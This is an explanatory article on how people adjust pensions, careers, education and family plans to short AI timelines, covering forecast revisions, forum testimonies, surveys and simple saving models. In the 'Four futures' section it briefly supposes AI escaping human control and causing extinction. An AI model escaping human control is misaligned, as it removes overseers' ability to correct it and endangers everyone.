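# Personal life decisions made on short AI timelines

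## What does it mean to plan a life around short AI timelines, and who does it?

Some people expect artificial intelligence to match or exceed human ability within a few years, and they have begun to plan their lives around it. They pay less into pensions, change careers, put off having children, or spend money they would otherwise have saved for retirement. Nate Soares does not save for retirement. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. Some students have dropped out of university, and CNN has reported on parents' worries about the prospect of such AI.

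The reasoning starts from the fact that most large personal decisions trade something now for something later. A worker gives up part of each month's pay for an income at seventy, and a student gives up four years of wages for a better career. If the later benefit never comes, or comes in a form that makes the sacrifice pointless, the trade was a bad one.

An *AI timeline* is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, ideally expressed as probabilities over a range of dates. People with *short timelines* believe that transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years, and many of them say two or three. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and *superintelligence* means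 AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

AGI and superintelligence are defined by what a machine can do and transformative AI by its effects on society, so they need not arrive together, and forecasts for them can be decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey. Rewording the question without changing the definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

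So a date is of little use to a person making plans unless they know what event it refers to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, separates the time until a system has some capability from the time until it affects the physical world, the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and the time until everyone is dead. A student choosing a course needs to know when employers will stop hiring graduates. Someone choosing a pension contribution needs to know whether money will still buy anything in forty years, and whether they will be alive to spend it.

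### Four futures

The personal choices are based on four rough scenarios for what happens next. Few people are certain of any one of them, and most who think about it give some weight to several.

The first is extinction. AI escapes human control, or people use it to build weapons that nobody can contain, and everyone dies. Pensions and degrees are then worth nothing beyond whatever pleasure or use they gave beforehand. Prominent figures in the field give this outcome, or something like it, odds that would ground an airline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several: Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given 25% to things going very badly. (These are chances of catastrophe,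 and they carry no date by themselves. On Hinton's numbers a person is still more likely than not to grow old.)

The second picture is shared abundance, in which AI does most of the work, goods become very cheap, and governments or companies spread the proceeds widely, perhaps through a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Saving would be mostly pointless here too, because nobody would need the money.

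In the third, AI takes most of the jobs but the wealth goes to the people who own the machines. People who own little when AI replaces labour, and so can never catch up, are popularly called the *permanent underclass*. Savings matter more in this future than today, because people who lack them can no longer make up for it by earning wages.

The fourth is the *ordinary future*, in which AI changes life no more than the internet did. Pensions, degrees and careers keep roughly their present value, and anyone who gave them up because they expected short timelines has made a serious mistake.

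Two people who agree on the date of AGI can still behave in opposite ways if they assign different probabilities to these four futures. Someone who expects mainly extinction or abundance has little reason to save, while someone with the same timeline who fears the third future has good reason to. Both of the following examples come from *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a 2022 question thread on LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed AI risk for many years. One contributor kept a broad index fund that they said would pay off only if humans keep AI under control, there is little or no basic income, shares still give a return, and money is still useful to the owner. They thought this combination was unlikely but held the fund anyway. A doctor in India reached a similar policy by reasoning that money would make no difference in the best and worst cases, so it made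 sense to choose bets that would pay off in the cases where it would.

Contributors to that thread disagreed about the third future. The doctor suspected that if a small group controlled a superintelligence, only billionaires would have enough to bargain with, and people with ordinary savings would be treated no better than people with none. Another contributor doubted that capital was safe, since AI might disrupt financial markets as much as wages. If either is right, modest savings protect mainly against a slow transition, with some years of mass unemployment in an economy that otherwise still works.

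### Where the forecasts stand, and how they have moved

The best-known short-timeline forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has publicly revised its dates several times since then, both earlier and later. These revisions matter to anyone thinking of planning their life around a single date.

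The authors' forecasts first moved later. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which had taken a more conservative view from the start, tracked the authors' median dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. (A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.) During 2025, three of the authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their medians towards FutureSearch's later dates.

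Checking the scenario's predictions for 2025 gave some support to the drift. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numbers with actual events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that rate, the leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI itself. By July, with more data, they put the pace nearer 75%.

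Meanwhile, the forecasts had reversed direction and were getting earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland shifted his by a similar amount. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight further shortening.

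In November, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this estimate into an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4%.

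The new forecast covers two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Now the whole group thinks it will likely come in 2027. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. They give that a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028.

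The authors published in a hurry and acknowledge that there may be modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. With an estimate of 35–65%, the group most associated with the year 2027 thinks white-collar work is about as likely as not to last beyond it.

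Others moved in the same direction that month. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop. Mowshowitz thought the new dates were a little too early. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI development.

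Recent history favours the people who forecast early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had expected too little. The general public and the superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, as did Todd in March 2025, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, Sarma and colleagues point out that there is no set of resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. The 18 months are evidence about the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence about the last step, from very capable AI to a world where a pension is useless.

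A student who started a four-year degree in September 2025 would expect to graduate in the summer of 2029. Around the new year, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029, just after graduation. By spring it had moved to mid-2028, a year before graduation. By November the whole group expected a harder milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027, about halfway through the degree. A student who followed each update might have enrolled, wavered and dropped out within fifteen months, and another update could make them wish they had stayed. Mowshowitz's advice applies here, although he was writing about plans for handling superintelligence. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when 2027 passes uneventfully.

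### What people say they changed

Most first-hand accounts come from the AI safety community, the researchers, campaigners and forum writers who work on preventing AI catastrophe. Many of them have links to LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The 2022 LessWrong thread is the richest collection of these accounts. Its opening question was based on transformative AI being about 20 years away, which is too long to count as a short timeline, but several people who answered assumed five or ten years.

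The financial changes were mostly modest. One contributor put less into a 401(k), a tax-advantaged US workplace retirement account, because the money would be out of reach for almost four decades, and put more into investments they could use sooner. Another had lived very frugally to retire early, but gave up that goal and began to spend. A third kept a steady job with the goal of retiring early, because giving up the savings would have made them anxious.

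People's career plans changed more. A particle physicist was switching to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, partly out of altruism and partly because they did not want to die or see friends die. The Indian doctor planned to avoid radiology and surgery, which machines might take over early, in favour of fields such as psychiatry, where patients want a human being; to start no specialist training longer than ten years; and to gain citizenship of a richer country before unemployment hit. The doctor still meant to marry and have children, but thought the children would probably not reach adulthood.

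A good many answers had nothing to do with money or work. One person had gone back to a partner of about ten years after a break-up, and another had finally asked people out. Someone with a tooth-grinding problem decided against an uncomfortable mouth guard, since the damage it would prevent lay too far off. A recluse living with their parents wrote that the thought of dying before forty had made them consider leaving home, then admitted to not having done it. (A later reply from the same person described a stay on a friend's farm.)

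Answers in an Effective Altruism Forum thread from about the same time were more somber. One parent had opted out of workplace pensions and put off having a second child, whom both spouses badly wanted, after their timeline shortened sharply in 2020. The parent was spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their spouse and child lived in Boston, and wrote that they would probably have settled in Boston if they had kept their 30-year timeline from 2019. Their mood had mostly returned to normal, apart from small flashes of sadness every day. Another contributor, whose timeline had shortened by some 20 years within a few months, compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis with uncertainty and a good deal of isolation. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped. They also moved into AI work, threw more parties and spent more freely, but kept saving for retirement.

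Others changed little. A parent wrote on LessWrong that they had thought a lot about which careers would still make sense for their two young daughters, but had mostly done nothing beyond encouraging whatever the girls liked. One commenter argued that someone who estimates AGI is 10 to 200 years away probably shouldn't do anything strange yet, and should watch for signs that it is five to ten years away before switching from long-term saving to near-term spending.

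These accounts show what kinds of changes people make, but they are a poor guide to how common each change is, because the respondents chose themselves. A question about how timelines affect your life attracts people whose lives have been affected, and both threads ran on websites where AI risk was already a common subject. The same commenter noted that most sceptics weren't arguing about timelines but getting on with their lives. Neither thread followed up with respondents, so it is unknown whether the second child was born or the doctor emigrated.

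### September 2026

For years, only a few overlapping communities were concerned with this. It reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic to leave the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote on X, and he gave the end of the decade as the date.

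Evan Hubinger, a colleague who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied in agreement. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety lead, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

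Coxon's decision to leave was itself based on short timelines, and it was costly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). That he left anyway weakens critics' common suspicion that AI companies use such warnings to promote their products.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's resignation post, which passed 100 million views within days, with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg credits timing more than argument. Public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so the warning reached people who already distrusted the industry. He also cites the "availability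 cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep meeting it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason for anyone to shorten their own timeline. Hubinger's estimate might be a reason, since he works close to the systems, but it was news only to people who had not been following the subject.

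The episode did change who was asking. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, describes a friend, an arts reporter on a local paper with no connection to technology, who asked in a group chat what she should do about the coming apocalypse. Forlini had no answer, and complained that Coxon offered none either, since he was appealing to other researchers in the laboratories. An arts reporter who takes the warning seriously can't resign from Anthropic. She has to decide what to do about her savings, job and family plans, and the people sounding the alarm had given her no advice on any of them.

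### How many people have changed their plans?

Most Americans now worry about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's post, found 73% of respondents concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covered a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics or the economy more than they feared climate change or not having enough money for the future. But people can report concern to a pollster without acting on it, and someone alarmed about extinction can still pay into a pension every month.

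Two surveys come closer to measuring behaviour. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed about 3,800 US college students in October 2025. Among those studying for a bachelor's degree, 42% had thought at least a fair amount about changing their major because of AI, and 16% of all the students said they had already changed their major or field. The non-profit Jobs for the Future surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in November 2025 for *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026). About 11% were changing career path because of AI and another 12% planned to do so soon, while 55% saw no need. Among those aged 16 to 34, 44% had considered a change of career, compared with 4% of workers aged 55 and over.

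Neither sample is fully representative. Gallup drew its students from a panel that people opt into, and Jobs for the Future deliberately included extra people from several groups, among them people of colour, who were more likely than others to report changing their plans. A larger problem is that the questions in both surveys were about the effect of AI in general. A student who drops graphic design for nursing because image generators have undercut illustrators may expect an otherwise ordinary future. That is a normal response to a changing job market, and it still assumes a long career. Deciding not to save for a pension because there may be no old age is a different kind of decision, and neither survey separates the two.

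No survey appears to have asked people directly whether they changed their savings, studies or family plans because of when they expect advanced AI. The question seems to be missing both from national polls and from the occasional surveys that LessWrong, the effective altruism movement and Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many of the same readers, run of their members or readers. The number of people who live this way is therefore unknown, even within the communities where the idea is most familiar.

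## How should an uncertain forecast change a personal decision?

In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, wrote that AI was likely to bring serious changes in perhaps two to five years. In his personal life he still mostly acted as though it wouldn't, saving for retirement, booking dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raising his children for a world roughly like that of the recent past.

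He argues that most futures with extremely capable AI are either very good or very bad. If everyone ends up rich, or dead, it hardly matters how one household saved, spent or invested. Private decisions matter most if AI changes life about as much as the internet did, so he plans for that, even though he thinks a bigger change is likely.

### Futures in which a choice matters

For each possible future *i*, let *p*ᵢ be its probability and *d*ᵢ be how much better the person's life would be there with the choice than with the alternative (negative if worse). The choice is a good one if *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … is greater than zero. A future in which the choice makes no difference adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is.

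But a sacrifice made today makes a difference in every future. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), John-Clark Levin starts from almost the same premise as Kaufman but gives nearly the opposite advice. He recommends taking the family trip to Italy now, because if AGI goes well, the money saved would add little to a much richer life, and if it goes badly, the traveller may be dead. Levin concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually benefit more from spending a dollar today than after 2050.

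Kaufman's argument applies unchanged when two options require the same sacrifice now and differ only later, such as two funds inside one pension. The test is stricter when one option requires an extra sacrifice *C* today for a benefit *B* that comes only in an ordinary future. If that future has probability *p*, the sacrifice is worth making when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, so at even odds the benefit must be more than twice the sacrifice. A commenter on Rudolf Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* wrote that personal planning can mostly ignore futures in which everyone dies soon, but conceded that those futures make saving less valuable relative to spending. They thought the effect was small unless such futures were very probable.

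The prospect of a good future, the "rich" half of Kaufman's pair, can also be the main reason for caution today. Levin advises against motorcycles because AI-driven medicine may let people live far longer than they now expect, so a fatal crash at 35 could take away several times the 45 or so years a rider has in mind.

A bigger gap in the argument is the future in which jobs vanish and wealth stays with the owners of the machines. Laine argues that money would still exist there unless a single AI system planned the whole economy. Suppose someone gives 30% each to extinction, abundance and the ordinary future, and 10% to this one. Suppose also that savings are worth five times as much to a person who can no longer earn as they are in the ordinary future. The ordinary future then adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the case for saving, and the jobless one adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The least likely of the four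 has become the strongest reason to save. (The five is a guess. It could be close to zero if, as the Indian doctor on LessWrong suspected, ordinary savings would buy nothing from whoever controlled the machines.)

The answer changes again for emergency preparations. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such preparations help only in disasters that are bad but survivable, such as an AI-enabled pandemic or cyberattack. They do nothing if everyone dies and are unnecessary if life carries on as normal. The post suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on broadly useful steps that don't depend on guessing the exact disaster. Kaufman's rule is still a good one, but it doesn't always favor planning for an ordinary future. A person has to work out which futures each choice would help in.

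### Turning a timeline into the chance of an ordinary future

The other thing a person needs is *p*, the probability that life will still be ordinary when the benefit is due. The simplest way to get it from a timeline is to assume a constant *annual hazard*: the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet, is the same every year. If a forecast has a median of *m* years, the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived after *t* years is then

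2^(−*t*/*m*).

If the yearly risk is constant, a median of five years implies a risk of about 13% a year. The chance of an ordinary future then halves every five years, falling to 1/64, or about 1.6%, by year 30. To be worthwhile, a sacrifice that helps only in an ordinary old age 30 years away would have to bring a benefit 64 times as large as what was given up.

This calculation accounts for uncertainty about the date but assumes the forecast itself is correct. Suppose the same person gives a 20% chance that a rival forecast, with a median of 50 years, is correct instead. Under the rival forecast, the chance of an ordinary future at year 30 is 2^(−0.6), or 66%. The combined chance is 0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 66%, or about 14%. The benefit now has to be only about seven times as large as the sacrifice.

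| Years from now | Own forecast (median 5 years) | Rival forecast (median 50 years) | 80% own, 20% rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 93% | 59% |
| 10 | 25% | 87% | 37% |
| 20 | 6% | 76% | 20% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 66% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 57% | 12% |

More than nine-tenths of the 14% chance of an ordinary future at year 30 comes from the rival forecast. If the person shortens their own median from five years to three, that chance falls only to 13%. If they double the rival's weight to 40%, it rises to 27%. Over five years, the person's own median matters more. Shortening it cuts the chance of an ordinary future from 59% to 44%, while doubling the rival's weight raises it only to 67%. So the latest forecast update is worth following for someone considering a two-year course, but close to irrelevant for someone setting a pension contribution. The pension decision depends on how likely the whole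 short-timeline view is to be wrong.

The rival forecast's 50-year median is reasonable, since it falls between the two medians, 2047 and 2116, of the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite. With a 20% weight on the rival, the chance of an ordinary future at year 30 is about 9% using the earlier date and about 17% using the later one. There is a fair case for a lower weight, because the survey is three years old and Todd found that nearly all forecasters have since underestimated progress. But even a 5% weight leaves nearly a 5% chance of an ordinary future at year 30, three times the chance if the rival gets no weight.

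Some of the uncertainty is about what people will do. Mowshowitz thinks laboratories or governments may slow or halt frontier development, which would make timelines longer. The models can also be wrong, as when November's speed-up surprised Lifland and colleagues. Progress was faster than they expected, so the error doesn't support a later date, but it does show how far off a careful model can be.

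Published forecasts often include much of this doubt already. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes this point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, using Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, about four years away, but Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance that it would happen within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. A constant hazard with a four-year median would leave only a 1.3% chance of it taking more than 25 years. Kokotajlo has since shortened his timeline, but a forecast of this shape gives far more probability to decades without such AI than its median suggests. Anyone who adopts such a forecast and then adds a rival forecast at full weight risks counting the same doubt twice.

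Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years. He thinks everyone should have a broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree and no one is in a good position to say who is right. He adds that a broad distribution doesn't entitle anyone to pick the date they like best. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't erupt just because experts also find that outcome credible.

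Each of these percentages is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived, which differs slightly from the chance that a pension pays out. Money could stay valuable after AI arrives, as Laine expects, and people can die or lose their savings for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Option value and what can be undone

The passage of time provides evidence about which forecast is right. In the example above, the rival forecast starts with a weight of 20%. If ten years pass without transformative AI, that weight should rise to about 47%, because such a decade is much more likely under the rival than under the short forecast. A person who has kept their choices open can then adjust their plans to the new weight.

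*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose someone must choose between two courses of action, each equally likely to be the right one. The right course is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so choosing today is worth 5 on average. Waiting a year reduces the value of either outcome by 1. If the person learns which course is right during that year, waiting is worth 9. If they learn only enough to raise their chance of choosing correctly to 60%, waiting is worth 5, the same as choosing now. The value of keeping a choice open therefore depends on how much the person will learn before it closes.

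In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns policymakers against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, since it probably won't until events are already happening. Individuals are somewhat better placed, because many of their decisions depend on smaller facts than the date of AGI. A trainee translator, for example, can see whether agencies are still hiring translators. Sarma and colleagues give governments similar advice. They say that workforce policy can respond to observed job losses and wages, and that planners should name in advance the observable signs that would make them reassess. They also caution that AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and that policy did not change dramatically after any one of them. A person who plans to reconsider "when AI can do my job" could easily let the moment pass in the same way, so setting a date to review the decision may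 work better.

Keeping options open can justify turning down a good return. Kaufman came to think it plausible that his solar panels were a mistake, because money in an investment account would have stayed available for other uses. He also said he might prefer renting if he didn't already own a home.

The table lists five common choices from easiest to hardest to undo. The last two columns show what a person loses by acting on a short timeline if AI progress turns out to be slow, and by carrying on as normal if it turns out to be fast.

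| Choice | What it takes to undo | Acted, and AI was slow | Carried on, and AI was fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing pension contributions | Restarting them, though missed employer top-ups rarely come back | A smaller pension, by an amount that grows with the length of the pause | Some spending forgone, partly recoverable by early withdrawal |
| Taking a leave of absence | Returning by the agreed date | Some months of pay or progress | Some months on work or study that never paid off |
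| Resigning | Finding a new job, perhaps at a lower level | Lost income, seniority and unvested shares | The last ordinary years spent in a job the person wanted to leave |
| Selling a house | Buying again, with fees, at the new price | Possibly being priced out of the area | Money tied up in a building when it was needed elsewhere |
| Letting the fertile years pass | Often impossible | A permanent loss for someone who wanted children | Facing upheaval or catastrophe with a young child |

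Continuing to pay into a pension is easier to reverse than pausing contributions. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz noted that an American can empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10% penalty plus the tax due, and that the accumulated tax advantages are expected to outweigh the penalty within not too many years. A saver who kept contributing and turns out to have been wrong can therefore get most of the money back, provided they see the change coming while money still buys things. Someone who wrongly paused for fifteen years has no equivalent way to recover the lost growth.

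In the last row, both choices are hard to undo, because a couple can't reverse having a child or extend their fertile years at will. Levin advises against rushing into parenthood because he expects fertility medicine to make having children in one's forties roughly as routine by the 2030s as it is now in one's thirties. But that expectation depends on the same AI forecast. If AI progress is slow, the medical advances will probably be slow too, and the couple will find that out when it is too late to choose again. In a comment below his post, Levin put the chance of AGI before 2037 at more than 80%. A woman who is 35 now will be 46 in 2037, and by those odds she has up to a one-in-five chance of reaching that age without AGI.

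People may also notice the harm from underpreparing more readily than the harm from overpreparing. Sarma and colleagues observe that failing to prepare for advanced AI would produce vivid harms with an obvious cause, while the harms of excessive precaution are diffuse and delayed, and so easy to underweight. They were discussing regulation, but a pension shortfall is also diffuse and delayed.

### What is best for oneself, and what helps prevent catastrophe

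So far this section has considered what is best for the person deciding. Many people with short timelines also want to reduce the danger from AI, and that goal can lead them to different choices under the same forecast.

At home, Kaufman plans for a world where AI is no big deal. At work, he takes a two-to-five-year forecast seriously, because AI makes it easier for attackers to design pathogens, which makes a comprehensive detection system urgent. These choices are consistent because they serve different purposes. When he decides how much to save, he takes the probabilities of different futures as given and can ignore the catastrophic ones, since his savings wouldn't help in them. But his detection work is trying to make catastrophe less likely, so those futures matter most there.

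The two motives also require different levels of confidence. In his 2023 advice, Mowshowitz argued against taking on large debts in the expectation of never repaying them. A borrower who intends to repay in 2033 must start preparing now, and so gains little to spend. One who doesn't will be in real trouble if the debt still comes due. Such a bet needs very high confidence that the world will change drastically, and soon. He thought a person needs far less certainty to campaign about AI risk or work on it. Someone who gives a 10% chance to human extinction within ten years should expect a 90% chance of being around when the loan falls due, but still has an excellent reason to spend a career trying to lower the risk.

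The two motives can conflict directly over money, because a dollar donated to reduce the risk can't also be saved. A commenter on *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread, thought that donating to reduce the risk might be the most altruistic use of spare cash, but that it wouldn't hurt to keep some in case money still matters after AGI. The commenter thought savings were worth more to people whose jobs AI would soon automate, and that being able to change direction quickly was probably worth even more than savings.

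Short timelines don't always favour quick projects, even for an altruist. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much impact. He then calculated that the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, because he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. On the five-year median used above, it would keep half, which is a serious loss but might still leave it better than the alternatives. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He does accept one strong argument for quick projects. Fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, so each person's early work is more valuable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad timelines* went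 further, arguing that work aimed at short timelines generally remains useful if AI is slow, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI is fast.

People working towards a shared goal can also specialise in different timelines, with some preparing for 2027 while others train students or build institutions for the 2040s. Ord favoured this approach in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought it a mistake to act as if one horizon were certain and let everyone else do the same. But dividing the work doesn't protect a person's own finances. A researcher who works only on the dangers of the next two years can rely on colleagues to cover the 2040s at work, but will still need their own money for rent at seventy.

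## Should you save less for retirement?

Retirement contributions take longer to pay off than almost anything else in a household budget, so short timelines weaken the case for them more than for most other sacrifices. Several prominent people have publicly drawn that conclusion. Nate Soares still has the 401(k) he opened as an engineer at Google, but in October 2026 he told a podcast that he had paid nothing into it for a decade. When the host asked whether he thought humanity would more likely than not be gone within ten years, he said yes. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares doesn't consider this inevitable and does what he can to stop it.

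Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had given a similar reason a year earlier. Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article, that Hendrycks expected everything to be fully automated before he could draw on any retirement fund, if people were still around.

Elon Musk gives the same advice for a more optimistic reason. On a podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, explains that Musk expects AI, robots and new energy technology to produce so much that everyone will have enough income to buy whatever they want. Musk repeated the claim on X in late October, replying to a user who cited the expected abundance to justify some questionable spending. Dellinger (2026),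 in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions*, wondered why Musk had recently been so worried about the national debt if he expected such abundance.

### Doom and abundance

Soares and Musk disagree about nearly everything relevant here, but they reach the same policy on retirement saving because an extra dollar is of little use to someone who is dead or very rich. Economists use a number called *risk aversion*, written γ, to measure how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If someone spends *c*, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−γ) to them. At γ = 2, a common choice, a person who becomes ten times richer gets a hundredth as much value from an extra dollar as before, which is close to zero for planning purposes.

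The same logic implies that interest rates should rise. People who expect riches will want to borrow against them, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues, and people who expect doom will prefer to spend what they have, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) traces the effect in long-term assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US Treasury bonds. But Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that interest rates over 30 to 50 years, after inflation, were low. They concluded that either advanced AI is further off than many people think or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. A saver who believes the markets are wrong has another reason to save less, because the interest doesn't compensate for the chance that the money will be useless.

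What to do with the money instead depends on whether you expect doom or abundance. Someone who expects extinction should soon take the trip to Italy that Levin recommends, while someone who expects abundance can take it later, when it will probably cost less and they will have more free time.

### Schrager's reply to Musk

The economist Allison Schrager answered Musk within weeks in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted in full. She goes through the possible futures and concludes that people would need savings in all but one. AI might resemble railways or electricity, which transformed life while US growth averaged just under 2% a year from 1850 to 1929. Share prices would then rise, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI instead disappoints, the data centres won't pay off, the stock market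 will fall for years, and the government will have less tax revenue to pay for what it has promised the old.

Schrager's most interesting case is that AI turns out to be unlike anything before it. If AI finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. She doubts that even the best robot nurse can replace human company, and expects carers' wages to rise as machines take over other work. Old age could then become more expensive even during an economic boom. She concedes that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but considers that far less likely and no basis for a retirement plan.

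Other replies to Musk gave less detail about possible futures and more about household expenses. Varghese (2026), writing for readers in the United Arab Emirates in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, notes that robots might make an apartment block cheaper to build, but rent near a particular school would still depend on how many homes there are and how many people want them. A migrant worker who hopes to live on Musk's "universal high income" also needs to know which country would pay it. Varghese would keep saving until he could quantify either the lower costs or the new income. The seven financial and technology specialists in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) likewise told workers to keep planning for retirement.

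None of this applies to the future Musk describes, where machines also provide care and someone distributes the proceeds. Schrager treats both that future and Soares's as too unlikely to plan around. So she disagrees with them mostly about probabilities, and the practical question is how much less to save as an ordinary future becomes less likely.

### Save X% as much?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests saving X% of what you would otherwise have saved, where X% is your estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you plan to retire. Someone who puts that chance at 50% would halve their contributions. The author proposed this as a compromise between people who had stopped saving and people who were saving more than usual, and suspected from some early calculations that the resulting amount was a little too low.

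A simple model shows the size of the shortfall. Suppose a person works for one period and is retired for another of the same length. They earn 1 while working, spend *c*₁ and save the rest. The savings grow by a factor *R* and pay for retirement spending of *c*₂. This works as planned if the future is ordinary, which has probability *p*; otherwise the savings turn out to be worthless. The person weights later well-being by β relative to present well-being, where a higher β means more patience.

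The plan is as good as it can be when moving one more dollar from work to retirement would bring no gain. The dollar is worth *c*₁^(−γ) now. Saved, it becomes *R* dollars, each worth *c*₂^(−γ), but only with probability *p* and weight β. Setting the two equal gives

*c*₂/*c*₁ = (*p*β*R*)^(1/γ).

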